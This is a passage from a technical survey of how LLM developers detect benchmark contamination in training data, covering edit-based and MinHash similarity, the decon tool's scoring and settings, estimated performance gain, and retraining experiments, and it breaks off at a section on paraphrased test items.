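An edit-based measure compares two texts character by character and counts the changes needed to turn one into the other. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, which describes a dataset of reasoning problems, used Indel similarity. The name comes from insertions and deletions, the only edits that it allows:

similarity = 100 × LCS(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|).

LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. A training question counts as contaminated if its LCS score against any benchmark item is at least 75%.

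Because gaps lower the score only slightly, the measure handles scattered edits well, but it handles extra text badly. The numerator can't exceed the length of the shorter text, so an item of 115 characters inside a training text of more than 153 always scores below 75%, even if the copy is perfect. Guha and colleagues therefore added a second rule, which discards a training question if it shares any 13-gram of tokens with an item. Each rule catches some copies that the other misses. The 13-gram rule catches a long item inside a longer text, and the Indel rule catches a copy with a change in every line. Both can still miss a short copy with a long introduction.

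They tested the combination on a dataset built for the purpose. Its 3,092 contaminated questions came from MATH500, GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Some were exact copies, and others were altered in one of three ways. The first alteration put the question inside a longer request. The second replaced several words with synonyms, renamed variables and rewrote numerical expressions in equivalent forms. The third changed punctuation, paragraph breaks and sentence order. The team also wrote 3,000 clean questions from scratch. The combined rules missed 12 of the contaminated questions, or 0.4%, and discarded 1.4% of the clean ones. A lower Indel threshold or a shorter n-gram significantly increased the share of clean questions discarded.

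This is one of the few published tests of a verbatim rule against known answers, but its figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy. The team tuned the thresholds on the same dataset, and none of the alterations rewrote a question completely. The clean questions were original, so they were less likely than real training data to contain the stock phrases that cause false positives. Even at a false-positive rate of 1.4%, the rules would discard 14,000 of every million clean questions.

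An edit-based score is also almost as high for a changed instance as for a copy. The altered muffin text has a new number and a different answer, but it shares 113 of 115 characters with the item and scores 98%.

### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

Another family of measures compares texts as sets. The program breaks each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of characters or tokens, and computes the Jaccard similarity of the two sets A and B:

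J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Computing J for every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so developers estimate it with MinHash. A hash function gives every shingle a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every shingle in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two minimums match exactly when the shingle with that number occurs in both texts. The probability of a match is therefore J. With 128 hash functions, the share of minimums that match is a good estimate of J.

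To find likely pairs quickly, the program divides these numbers into b bands of r numbers each and compares two texts only if all the numbers in at least one band match, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b. *Jais 3* uses 9 bands of 13 for most of its sources, with shingles of 13 characters, and describes this as a threshold of about 0.85. By the formula, a pair with a similarity of 0.70 has an 8% chance of becoming a candidate, a pair at 0.85 has a 69% chance, and a pair at 0.95 is almost certain to become one. The threshold is therefore gradual, and some pairs on either side of it are misclassified. *Olmo 3* uses 26 bands of 11, aiming for a threshold of 0.80, and then removes false matches by calculating the exact similarity of candidate pairs, except in very large groups, where it applies a stricter version of MinHash.

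Both projects use MinHash to delete near-duplicate training documents. It suits that job better than searching for benchmark items, because the Jaccard similarity J can never exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. A question with 30 shingles, copied into a page with 1,000, scores at most 0.03. The measure therefore works only for texts of similar length, such as two exercises.

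Long shared quotations can also inflate the measured overlap between records that otherwise differ. One Jais dataset records a program that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and each record includes the passages the program retrieved. With its default settings, MinHash would have removed 2,177 records from this dataset. Of these, 99.95% were false positives that shared retrieved passages but had different questions, reasoning and answers. After the developers excluded the retrieved text, MinHash flagged two records, one of them wrongly.

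### How the decon tool works

The Allen Institute for AI wrote a program called decon to clean the training data of Olmo 3, and several later projects have adopted it. The program combines ideas from the simpler rules. It starts from one shared n-gram, allows for small edits, and then scores how much of the item matches.

It first splits each benchmark item into a question and, if present, an answer and a passage. It then builds an inverted index that maps each n-gram in the questions to the items that contain it. The index fits in memory because the benchmarks are tiny compared with the training corpus.

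The program then reads each training document and looks up one n-gram at regular intervals. It can skip the n-grams in between because most lookups find nothing. When an n-gram is in the index, the items listed there become candidates. The program moves outwards from the hit in both directions, looks up the n-gram at each step, and records which candidates contain it. An n-gram may be missing only because someone inserted, deleted or changed a word, so the program keeps a candidate until it has 11 misses. The search ends when no candidates remain or there is no more of the document to check. Extremely common n-grams don't start this process. When the program finds one, it advances one token at a time until it finds a rarer match or no match.

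Each candidate now has a set of n-grams found in this stretch of the document. The program scores the question as

O = (total weight of the question's n-grams found) / (total weight of all its n-grams),

where the weight is the inverse document frequency, a number that is larger for rarer n-grams. Suppose that a question has ten n-grams, six from a stock instruction with a weight of 1 each and four from its distinctive part with a weight of 5 each. A document that contains only the instruction scores 6/26, or 0.23. Without weights it would score 0.6. The score counts distinct n-grams and ignores their order, so a jumbled text could in theory match, though *Olmo 3* reports no such case.

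Short questions must match more closely than long ones because they contain less information. Two settings, at 20 and 50 tokens, control how the requirement relaxes with length. The formula printed in *Olmo 3* does the opposite by multiplying the score of a long match by 0.8. This multiplier was presumably meant for the required score, which would then fall from 1 to 0.8 as the text gets longer. A question that passes this check gets a full score that also covers the other parts of the item.

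The default weights are 0.75 for the question and 0.25 for the answer if there is no passage, and 0.85 for the question and 0.15 for the passage if there is no answer. If the question has fewer than 20 distinct n-grams, the program multiplies its weight by 0.5 + 0.5 × N/20, where N is the number of distinct n-grams, and gives the weight it removes to the other parts. With N = 10, for example, the question's weight falls from 0.75 to about 0.56 and the answer's rises from 0.25 to about 0.44. An answer or a passage counts only if it appears close to the matching question. The program also lowers the total for short items, unless the match is perfect.

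With these weights, if a benchmark item has an answer and no passage, an exact copy of the question alone scores 0.75 by the published formula. The default threshold is 0.8, so decon can leave the question in the corpus, although it removes a copy that includes the answer. *Olmo 3*, however, describes a strong match on an informative question as sufficient to count as contamination.

Scoring the parts of an item separately helps with templates. The Olmo team found many training examples that copied a benchmark's fields exactly but put other words between them, often for complete test or validation splits. Much of this text came from existing collections, such as Flan, that were built by inserting benchmark data into templates. A rule that compared the whole item as one string could miss a short question and answer with a long instruction between them. The team concentrated its cleaning on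 the later stages of training, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end.

### Changing decon's settings

*K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes the best-documented modification of decon. The K2 team increased the length of the question n-grams from the default 5 tokens to 8, so that a match requires a longer overlap, and removed documents that scored 0.85 or higher.

Using 8-grams instead of 5-grams and raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 both make the definition stricter, and together they can let through a copy that differs by a single token. Suppose a copy of a 60-token question with no separate answer has one token changed near the middle. If all n-grams have equal weight, the copy matches 51 of 56 5-grams and scores 0.91, well above the default threshold of 0.8. With 8-grams it matches 45 of 53 and scores 0.849, just below 0.85, so the document is kept, leaving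 aside decon's adjustments for length. This may partly explain why most of the matches that the K2 team removed were near-exact copies.

The team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks but removed documents only for the 18 on which it reports results. Anyone who tests a K2 model on one of the other 190 can't assume that the corpus is free of overlap with it.

*Jais 3* uses decon with 8-token n-grams and the default threshold of 0.8, under which the edited 60-token question would still count as a match. Its developers, who had noticed a problem with the intervals between lookups, made a further change. A program that tests every m-th position is certain to hit a copied run of ℓ tokens only if

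m ≤ ℓ − n + 1.

With 8-grams and decon's default interval of 10, a matching run must be at least 17 tokens long to guarantee a hit. At that setting, 7.61% of the entries in the Jais benchmark index were at risk of being missed. The developers lowered the interval to 3, the largest value that guaranteed a hit for even the shortest entry. The guarantee covers only exact copies, because a changed token splits one run into two shorter ones.

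They also adapted the normalisation to Arabic, where the same word can be written with or without vowel marks and with different forms of some letters. The program converts these variants to one form in both texts before comparing them.

*FLUX* (2026), which describes a method for preparing web text, used decon to check about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks. The scan found matches in only 243 documents, or about four in a million. These accounted for 517 contaminated benchmark instances.

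### Shared text that is not leakage

Two texts can share a long passage because both quote a third. When the Jais developers scanned the data for their main training stage, 111,089 lines matched a benchmark item. They found that 95,400 of these lines (86%) matched only on text such as verses of the Quran, sayings of the Prophet or standard instructions. The most frequent such item matched 11,485 documents. The developers kept the 95,400 lines and removed the other 15,689.

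Decon gives rare n-grams more weight to prevent this, but it calculates the weights when it indexes the benchmarks, so they appear to reflect how rare a phrase is among benchmark items rather than in general. A verse that occurs in one benchmark item and ten thousand web pages would get the full weight of a rare phrase. Distinguishing it from a phrase that is rare everywhere requires human review or a count of how often it occurs in the corpus.

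Even people may not apply the distinction consistently. In a smaller scan of later-stage data, the Jais developers removed all but 3 of 1,955 flagged lines, although about half of the matches in Arabic Wikipedia were religious texts that both the article and the benchmark item quoted. The overlap in the main scan was concentrated in poetry benchmarks, which raise the same difficulty because a question about a famous poem has to quote text that also appears in anthologies.

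Verbatim overlap can flag a test item even when its question and answer were not in the training data, most clearly in reading tests. GPT-3's developers flagged 94% of the items in DROP, but when they checked the matching documents, every one contained only the passage, without the questions or answers. A model gains little from having seen the passage before, because the test supplies it anyway.

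### What developers disclose

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* found in 2024 that only 9 of 30 developers published overlap statistics or released their training data so that others could calculate them. Some of the largest developers have since described their rules for detecting overlap. They tend to report the match length and threshold, and less often the number of documents removed or the rule's errors.

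| Release | What counts as a match |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba, 2024) | A common sequence of at least 13 tokens and at least 60% of the shorter text |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | One shared 10-gram |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) | Five exact question-and-answer pairs in one document, or more than 40% overlap in 20-token runs |
| OpenThoughts3, from Guha and colleagues | An Indel similarity of 75%, or one shared 13-gram of tokens |
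| *Beyond Rephrasing* | One shared 13-gram |
| *MultiSynt/MT* | A shared n-gram that occurs fewer than 10 times in the corpus |
| *K2-Horizon* | A decon score of 0.85, with 8-token n-grams |
| *Jais 3* | A decon score of 0.8, with 8-token n-grams, followed by human review |

The rule for DeepSeek-R1 is the loosest of the large laboratories' rules, and it removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. Anthropic's five-pair rule targets pages that reproduce part of a multiple-choice benchmark, so it doesn't remove a page that quotes a single question. Anthropic also filters out documents that contain a canary string, a unique marker that benchmark makers insert so that developers can find copies. This filter also relies on a verbatim match, so it misses copies of the questions that don't include the marker.

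For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta measured the share of an item's tokens that were in 8-grams found in the corpus. For each benchmark, it chose the threshold at which contamination appeared to raise the score most. On some benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval, so many items matched that Meta could not estimate the effect. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* checks for verbatim overlap using both 8-grams and 13-grams of words before it uses an LLM judge.

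None of the rules in the table can detect a fully reworded or translated item. *K2-Horizon* states that its scan will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items, and *Jais 3* gives a similar warning. DeepSeek acknowledged the same limit for paraphrases and concluded that benchmarks released before 2024 might be contaminated.

Translation is a growing problem for verbatim matching because developers now translate training data in bulk. For a controlled training comparison, the *MultiSynt/MT* team removed benchmark matches from the English documents before translating them, while the wording could still be compared. The team did not filter its public corpus this way. The Jais models were trained on 30.9 billion tokens of Arabic that their developers had translated from K2-Horizon's pretraining data. If the K2 team's scan missed an English benchmark item that was then translated, the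 Jais scan could not match it to the English original.

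## How the settings decide which benchmarks count as contaminated

Two rules applied to the same corpus and benchmark can flag very different numbers of items. The counts don't show which rule is better, because nobody has a list of the items that gave the model an advantage. Singh and colleagues therefore compared rules by how the flagged items relate to scores. They used 13 benchmarks and seven models: four sizes of Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, and three of Pythia, a family of open models whose corpus is the Pile. These models are old, so their contamination rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The rules have changed much less, so the results on settings are still useful.

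Singh and colleagues compared four measures of verbatim overlap: the share of an item's n-grams that occur in the corpus, the share of its tokens inside matching n-grams, a token share that tolerates a few changed tokens, and the longest single match. They varied n from 8 to 20 tokens. They also varied the number of times a match had to occur in the corpus, the number of changed tokens it could contain, and the threshold.

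### Estimated performance gain

Their yardstick is the estimated performance gain, or EPG:

EPG = (score on the full benchmark) − (score on the clean subset).

If a rule flags a share f of the items, and the model's accuracy is A_F on the flagged items and A_C on the clean ones, the full score is f·A_F + (1 − f)·A_C. Subtracting A_C gives

EPG = f(A_F − A_C).

A modest difference in accuracy on half the benchmark therefore raises the gain much more than a large difference on two flagged items. Singh and colleagues assume that a rule with a higher gain identifies contamination better.

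When few clean items remain, the gain can be large by chance. They therefore divide it by a standard error:

z = EPG / (σ/√N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the item scores on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. For each model and benchmark, they choose the threshold with the highest z-score. If two thresholds give the same gain, this picks the one that flags fewer items.

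A contamination rule can hide the effect of copied items on a score. Suppose a model can solve half of a 1,000-item benchmark unaided, but its training corpus contains copies of 200 of the items, and it gets 90% of those right. Its full score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%, so the copies have added 8 percentage points.

| Rule | Copied items flagged | Other items flagged | Score on clean subset | EPG in points | z |
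|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 200 | 0 | 50% | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| Strict | 50 | 0 | 56.3% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Loose | 200 | 600 | 50% | 8.0 | 2.3 |
| Loose, with harder items among the 600 | 200 | 600 | 65% | −7.0 | −2.0 |

The strict rule leaves 150 copied items in the clean subset. These items raise the subset's score almost to that of the full benchmark, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

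The loose rule catches every copied item, but it also flags 600 harmless ones. If these are of average difficulty, the expected gain stays at 8 points, but the estimate is much noisier because only 200 clean items are left. The difference in accuracy between flagged and clean items also shrinks from 40 points to 10, which matters for direct comparisons of the two groups. In the last row, the model can solve only 45% of the 600 harmless items but 65% of the 200 that remain. The clean subset is then easier than the benchmark as a whole, so the copies seem to have lowered the score.

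Singh and colleagues saw this pattern in real benchmarks. When they raised the threshold slightly above zero, items with small overlaps moved back into the clean subset and the gain rose. Under the formula, the gain can rise this way only if the model did worse on those items than on the rest of the clean subset. Math word problems were especially prone to this pattern, because fragments such as "a mosaic with chips of" match by accident. The model plausibly did worse on the matching problems because long word problems are harder than short ones and also contain more n-grams that could match something. The rarity weights in *Olmo 3* are a later attempt to discount fragments that match by accident.

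Singh and colleagues' Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM) compares measures whose thresholds mean different things by plotting the gain against the percentage of items flagged. The curve rises where loosening the rule flags additional items on which the model does better than on the remaining clean ones, and falls where the model does worse on them. The plot depends only on how a measure ranks the items, so it shows whether two measures really differ or would agree with different thresholds.

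### Two tokens more or less

PIQA has about 1,800 questions on everyday physical tasks, each with two possible solutions. 67.9% of its items share at least one 8-gram with the Llama 1 training corpus, but only 33.8% share a 10-gram. The largest Llama model's gain from contamination never exceeded about 4 points when n was 10 or more, but it was higher when n was 8. An evaluator who chose 10-grams would therefore have counted as clean many items that were raising the model's score.

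Values of n above 8 missed such items in almost every benchmark. Requiring a match to occur more than once in the corpus did too, although it seems reasonable to expect a single occurrence among more than a trillion tokens to have little effect. Singh and colleagues think these settings help explain why earlier developers often found a lot of contamination but little effect from it.

The number of changed tokens allowed in a match had little effect on how items ranked. Allowing five instead of none raised the scores of individual items, in one case by 0.54, but the rank correlation between the two versions was at least 0.978 for every benchmark and corpus. Changing the allowance therefore mostly means choosing a new threshold. The allowance covers only substitutions, so an inserted word still breaks the match.

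The choice of measure mattered more. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP (a set of basic programming problems), only the longest-match score gave a statistically significant gain for any model. On MMLU, longest match gave a significant gain for all seven models, while each of the other three measures did so for only two or three. Over the whole study, longest match gave significant gains for 54 model-benchmark pairs, and the other measures for 33 to 37.

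The pooled measures ranked items better than longest match on HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most likely continuation of a short description, and to a lesser degree on PIQA. The evaluators scored both tests by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the full text of each answer. A short phrase from the right answer may become more probable because it occurs on many unrelated pages, and longest match leaves out most of these phrases. The ranking improved when the researchers counted only matches inside the answer, which supports this explanation. They doubt that such matches should count as contamination, since the fault may lie in this way of scoring answers.

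In two other benchmarks, COPA (a test of cause and effect) and SIQA (a test of reasoning about social situations), the loosest settings flagged up to about half of the items, but no measure gave a significant gain for any model. The SIQA result is more informative because SIQA has about 1,900 items, so the standard error is below 2 points even with half of them. The COPA set had 100 items. If 50 of them are clean and a model gets 80% of those right, the standard error is nearly 6 points, so a real gain of several points could go unnoticed.

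### A threshold for each benchmark and model

The best threshold varied widely between benchmarks. For the Llama models it was about 0.05 on Big Bench Hard (a collection of 23 difficult tasks), 0.08 on MMLU, 0.13 on PIQA and 0.25 on HellaSwag. Some of this variation arises because each figure uses the best measure for that benchmark. But even among benchmarks where longest match was always the best measure, the threshold ranged from 0.05 to about 0.2. The threshold varied much less across model sizes, with a standard deviation of 0.02 within a benchmark, compared with 0.1 between benchmark averages.

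These values are far below PaLM's 70% and Llama 2's upper cut-off of 80%. *Infini-gram mini* takes its cut-offs from Llama 2 but applies them to character substrings instead of tokens. A cut-off may not separate harmful from harmless overlap equally well after such a change.

Whether an item counts as contaminated can also depend on the model, as one GSM8K problem shows. It asks how many wheels Henry will have left from a box of 650 after assembling 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match in the Llama 1 corpus is "cars and 73 motorcycles", but the number before it in the training text is 84, not 57. The item's longest-match score is 0.115. The best thresholds on GSM8K were 0.12 for the two smaller Llama models and 0.10 and 0.11 for the two larger ones. Taken at face value, these thresholds make the item clean for the smaller models and contaminated for the larger ones, although all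 four trained on text from the same corpus.

Only the larger models got the problem right. Singh and colleagues think the match is probably a real case of contamination that only the larger models could exploit, but they warn that a single answer is weak evidence. A larger model is also more likely to solve the problem unaided. If the training text was the same problem with 84 cars, its answer was 168, so the model could have learned the method from it but not the benchmark's answer.

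Because this approach uses the model's results to set the threshold, whether an item counts as contaminated depends on those results as well as on the item and the corpus. Human judgement can provide a threshold that doesn't depend on them. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, two annotators labelled 180 recent claims as contaminated or uncontaminated. The researchers then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on two embedding measures. Agreement with the labels peaked at a threshold of about 0.6, where one measure matched 75.6% of them and the other 82.2%.

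### How large the gains were

Singh and colleagues searched the Llama 1 corpus for overlap with 13 benchmarks. Using the best measure and threshold for each benchmark, they flagged more than half of the items on average in 8 of them. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 25 points on Big Bench Hard, 18 on the programming test HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. Estimated gains for the Pythia models were smaller, roughly 2 to 8 points, partly because their training corpus, the Pile, contained less overlap. The Llama models also gained more from each percentage point of flagged items.

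On TriviaQA, HellaSwag, COPA and PIQA, the smaller Llama models seemed to benefit more from overlap, perhaps because the larger ones already did well on the clean items and had less room to improve.

The largest figures should be read with caution. The tasks in Big Bench Hard range from evaluating logical expressions to sorting words alphabetically, and models score much higher on some than on others. If overlap is more common in the easier tasks, the clean subset will contain a higher proportion of items from the harder ones, and the gain will be positive even if the model memorised nothing. A threshold of 0.05 is also very low, because a run of ten matching tokens in a 200-token item is enough to reach it.

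Choosing the highest z-score from many measures, settings and thresholds will sometimes produce a significant result by chance, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. It can also exaggerate small differences between models. On MATH, the 7B and 13B Llama models had very similar curves, but the 7B model had a significant gain at one threshold and the 13B model had none at any.

### Easy items in the flagged set

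The gain on flagged items is a correlation, and those items may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to memorisation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports this problem with GPT-3. OpenAI's rule flagged 29% of PIQA, and the model's score was 3 points lower on the clean subset. But the score of a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, fell by a similar amount. OpenAI suspected that the flagged items were easier because the people who wrote PIQA had copied some of them from web pages. It couldn't prove this, so it marked the result with an asterisk.

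In a test on unscrambling words, the flagged overlaps were mostly palindromes such as "kayak" or other trivial cases, not solutions to real test items. Removing them made the test harder, so the score on the clean subset fell even though nothing had leaked.

A later Google study, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), applied the same rule to a corpus almost five times as large. PIQA was again one of the few benchmarks with a noticeably lower score on the clean subset, but only 93 of its 1,838 items (5%) overlapped with the corpus in both the question and the solution. The study warns that the clean subset may not come from the same distribution as the full benchmark. The gain is a valid measure only if the distributions match.

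The estimated gain can be too low or too high. In the made-up benchmark, the model can solve 50% of all items unaided and gets 90% of the 200 copied ones right. If the copied items are hard and it would have solved only 20% of them unaided, it solves 57.5% of the others and its full score is 64%. The estimated gain is then 6.5 points, but the copies actually added 14. If the copied items are easy and it would have solved 80% of them unaided, it solves 42.5% of the others and its full score is 52%. The estimated gain is then 9.5 points, but the copies added only 2.

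Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, used pairs of models from the Hubble project. One model in each pair trained on inserted test items and its twin did not, so the twin's score shows what the first model would have scored without them. In simulated tests of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, discarding the contaminated items recovered the twin's score if contamination was random. If the contaminated items were mainly hard ones, discarding them left an easier test and a biased score.

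To correct for contamination, they estimate how the model would have done on each contaminated item and use that estimate in place of its answer. This requires a second model to predict difficulty and a way to tell which items the first model memorised. The detectors they tried, which look for signs of memorisation in the model's output probabilities, were nearly perfect for items with 64 or more copies but little better than guessing for items that occurred once.

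A gain of zero doesn't show that the corpus was free of test items. In the loosest settings, up to about 90% of the items in GSM8K, MATH or MBPP had some overlap with the Pile, but the Pythia models showed no significant gain on them. Singh and colleagues' method treats such matches as false positives, though the researchers note that the models may instead have been too weak to memorise or use what they had seen. If a rule flags nearly everything or nearly nothing, either the flagged or the unflagged group is too small for the method to produce a result.

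They also warn against searching through measures with no plausible link to copying, since the search might select one that only picks out easy items. A measure can also be too lenient by flagging text from which the model learned something general. Any model that beats guessing must have learned its skill from somewhere in the corpus.

### Retraining on a filtered corpus

Retraining a model without the flagged text avoids much of this difficulty, because the evaluator compares two models on the same items. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most researchers have done it only with small models. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* describes experiments with GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile.

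The researchers first added test items to the corpus. One benchmark was SQuAD, a reading test scored from 0 to 100 by word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Its average score rose from 9.07 to 9.78 when they inserted only the passages, and to 11.45 when they also inserted the questions and answers. On three of the benchmarks, scores improved with repeated insertions up to about ten copies and then declined.

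The researchers then deleted training documents that matched a benchmark under a simple n-gram rule or under Llama 2's definition, with settings that usually removed between 3% and a little over 20% of the tokens. Deleting text that inflated the scores should have lowered them, but the scores showed no consistent pattern, and some models trained with more than 30% of the tokens removed did about as well as the original. The researchers conclude that much of the flagged text was not contamination.

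The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. Before any filtering, the model scored 22.87% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and about 9 out of 100 on SQuAD. Contamination can have added little to scores this low, so removing it would make little difference. The rules may have flagged text that doesn't inflate scores, or the model may have been too small to benefit from text that does.

For SQuAD, PaLM's rule with 5-grams and a 70% threshold flagged 0.0077% of the documents in the corpus for deletion, while Llama 2's rule with 6-grams and the same threshold flagged 76.38%, almost ten thousand times as many. Both rules measure how much of a sentence occurs in the benchmark, but PaLM's counts n-grams and Llama 2's counts tokens. That difference seems too small to explain the whole gap, so details of the implementation probably contributed. Raising the threshold for Llama 2's rule to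 80% reduced its share to 43.08%. PaLM's rule flagged so few documents that the researchers didn't retrain a model with it.

They also tested the common practice of comparing clean and dirty items. They sorted SQuAD's test items into Llama 2's categories and scored the model that had trained on all of the test questions and answers. It scored 9.92 on the 571 clean items, 10.21 on the 856 dirty ones, and an average of 11.37 on all the items outside the dirty group. Compared with the uncontaminated model, it gained about 1 point on the dirty items and about 1.8 on the others. A developer who saw only the small difference between clean and dirty items might have concluded that contamination had no effect.

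The test undermines the definition itself less than it seems to. The reported overlap percentages are the same for the contaminated and uncontaminated models, so the researchers apparently measured overlap with the original corpus, before the insertions. A scan of the final corpus would have found every inserted item.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) retrained a larger model on a cleaned corpus in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, which is mainly about vocabulary. They selected documents whose word frequencies resembled those of seven benchmarks, and compared models trained on them with models trained on random documents from the same source. At 1.34 billion parameters and 70 billion training tokens, the model trained on selected documents averaged 62.39%, compared with 58.26% for the model trained on random documents.

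Leaked test items could have caused this difference, so the team deleted the 0.13% of 630 million documents that shared a 13-gram with any of 12 benchmarks, then repeated the selection and training. The new scores were 62.17% and 58.77%, so the advantage shrank from 4.13 to 3.40 points, a change within the normal variation between runs. Discarding the 161 flagged test items out of 36,934 instead changed the advantage by no more than 0.05 points.

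Kim and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain the advantage. The evidence is good for word-for-word copies, but a paraphrase that shares no 13-gram with an item would remain after both kinds of removal. The result also makes estimated gains harder to interpret. If a corpus can raise scores just by using a benchmark's words in similar proportions, items with familiar wording may be easier for a model that has never seen those items, and may also be more likely to share a short n-gram with the corpus.

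### Passages without answers

Reading tests have some of the highest contamination rates because their passages often come from the web. GPT-3's rule flagged more than 90% of the items in each of QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, and the overlaps that the developers inspected in all three involved only the passages. Even so, GPT-3 scored about 7 points higher on the whole of DROP than on its clean subset, according to figures that Singh and colleagues compiled from earlier reports. Only about 7% of DROP's items were clean, so the difference could reflect which passages happened to be in that small group. Familiarity with the other passages may also have helped.

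Across all its benchmarks, OpenAI found no relation between the share of flagged items and the change in score. A quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their items flagged. OpenAI concluded that either its rule greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect, but it couldn't determine which with its method.

Kim and colleagues published a similar audit in 2026. They sampled up to a million documents from each of four public web corpora and looked for benchmark items that shared 13 consecutive words with them. In nine of the 12 benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched in any sample. The exceptions were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages), SciQ (science questions) and MMLU. All three had their highest rates in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value, where 11.25% of BoolQ items, 4.91% of SciQ items and 1.39% of MMLU items matched.

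The team attributes these matches to shared passages rather than leaked answers, since FineWeb-Edu contains a lot of encyclopedic text. This argument is strong for BoolQ, because the test already supplies the passage, which can't contain the yes or no label used for grading. It is weaker for SciQ and MMLU. The scan covered each item's passage, question and answer options but had no field for the correct answer, so a match doesn't show whether the answer was nearby. FineWeb-Edu had the most matches for both benchmarks and produced the best scores on them, and Kim and colleagues accept that overlap may have contributed. The retraining experiment doesn't resolve this, since its seven target benchmarks included SciQ but not BoolQ or MMLU.

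The amount of text searched matters as much as the rule. *GLaM* (2021), which documents a Google model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, applied GPT-3's rule and flagged 3,013 of BoolQ's 3,270 validation items, or 92%. BoolQ's passages are long, so n was almost certainly 13, as in Kim and colleagues' audit. The audit's highest figure for BoolQ is about an eighth as large, and one obvious reason is that a million web documents probably contain less than a thousandth as much text. A low rate in a sample is therefore no evidence of a low rate in the full corpus.

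### Comparing published figures

The table below combines results from these studies and one more. *QCBench* (2025), a set of 350 chemistry questions, includes a contamination check that combines 8-gram matching with approximate ("fuzzy") matching. Raising the fuzzy threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the number of suspected items from 26 to 13. Fuzzy matching found nothing at thresholds of 0.7 and above, so the 8-gram rule presumably flagged the remaining 13.

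Rows with the same letter use the same corpus and the same kind of count, so when they also cover the same benchmark, the difference between them comes from the rule. Rows with different letters can't be compared this way.

| Group and corpus | Benchmark | Rule | Share flagged | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Llama 1 corpus | PIQA | Any shared 8-gram of tokens | 67.9% of items | Gain above 4 points |
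| A. Llama 1 corpus | PIQA | Any shared 10-gram of tokens | 33.8% of items | Gain of about 4 points at most |
| B. GPT-3 corpus | PIQA | Any shared n-gram of words | 29% of items | 3 points, perhaps because flagged items are easier |
| B. GPT-3 corpus | DROP | Any shared n-gram of words | Over 90% of items | About 7 points, with only passages found |
| C. GLaM corpus | BoolQ | Any shared n-gram of words | 92% of items | Not reported |
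| D. Sample of FineWeb-Edu | BoolQ | Any shared 13-gram of words | 11.25% of items | Not measured for BoolQ |
| E. Sample of the Pile | SQuAD | PaLM's rule, 5-grams, 70% | 0.0077% of documents | Not tested |
| E. Sample of the Pile | SQuAD | Llama 2's rule, 6-grams, 70% | 76.38% of documents | No consistent pattern across Llama 2 settings |
| E. Sample of the Pile | SQuAD | Llama 2's rule, 6-grams, 80% | 43.08% of documents | No consistent pattern across Llama 2 settings |
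| F. QCBench's reference corpus | QCBench | 8-grams, fuzzy threshold 0.5 | 7.43% of items | Not reported |
| F. QCBench's reference corpus | QCBench | 8-grams, fuzzy threshold 0.9 | 3.71% of items | Not reported |

PIQA's contamination rate ranges from 29% to 67.9% across two corpora and three rules. Within group A, using the longer n-gram halves the rate. The difference between groups A and B could come from the corpus, the n-gram length, or counting words instead of tokens, and the published figures don't separate these causes.

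Developers still compare full and clean scores, usually with one rule and one threshold. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models for robots and other devices, reports mostly small differences for its 600-million-parameter model and no systematic drop on the clean subsets. Its developers combined a 5-gram search of the pretraining corpus with an embedding search of the fine-tuning data. Small differences could mean that contamination was harmless, or that the rule left harmful items in the clean subset. Results at several thresholds would help to distinguish these cases, and would take little extra work once the overlap scores exist. Singh and colleagues recommend that developers report the threshold, the share of items flagged and the estimated gain together.

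Authors often repeat contamination rates without saying how they were defined. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) argue for releasing benchmarks in a form that models can't learn from. As evidence that contamination is widespread, they mention that GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of some benchmarks and that Llama 2 had significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU, but they give no rule or threshold for either figure. According to Singh and colleagues' compilation, the share of MMLU at Llama 2's 80% cut-off was between 8 and 11%. The benchmarks with over 90% of their items flagged include the three reading tests for which OpenAI found the passages in its corpus but none of the answers.

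## When different wording counts as the same item

N-gram rules can miss test items that have been paraphrased. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reworded whole test sets until the usual filter no longer matched them, then trained small models on the reworded items. On the original items, these models scored about as high as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

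### Training on a reworded test set

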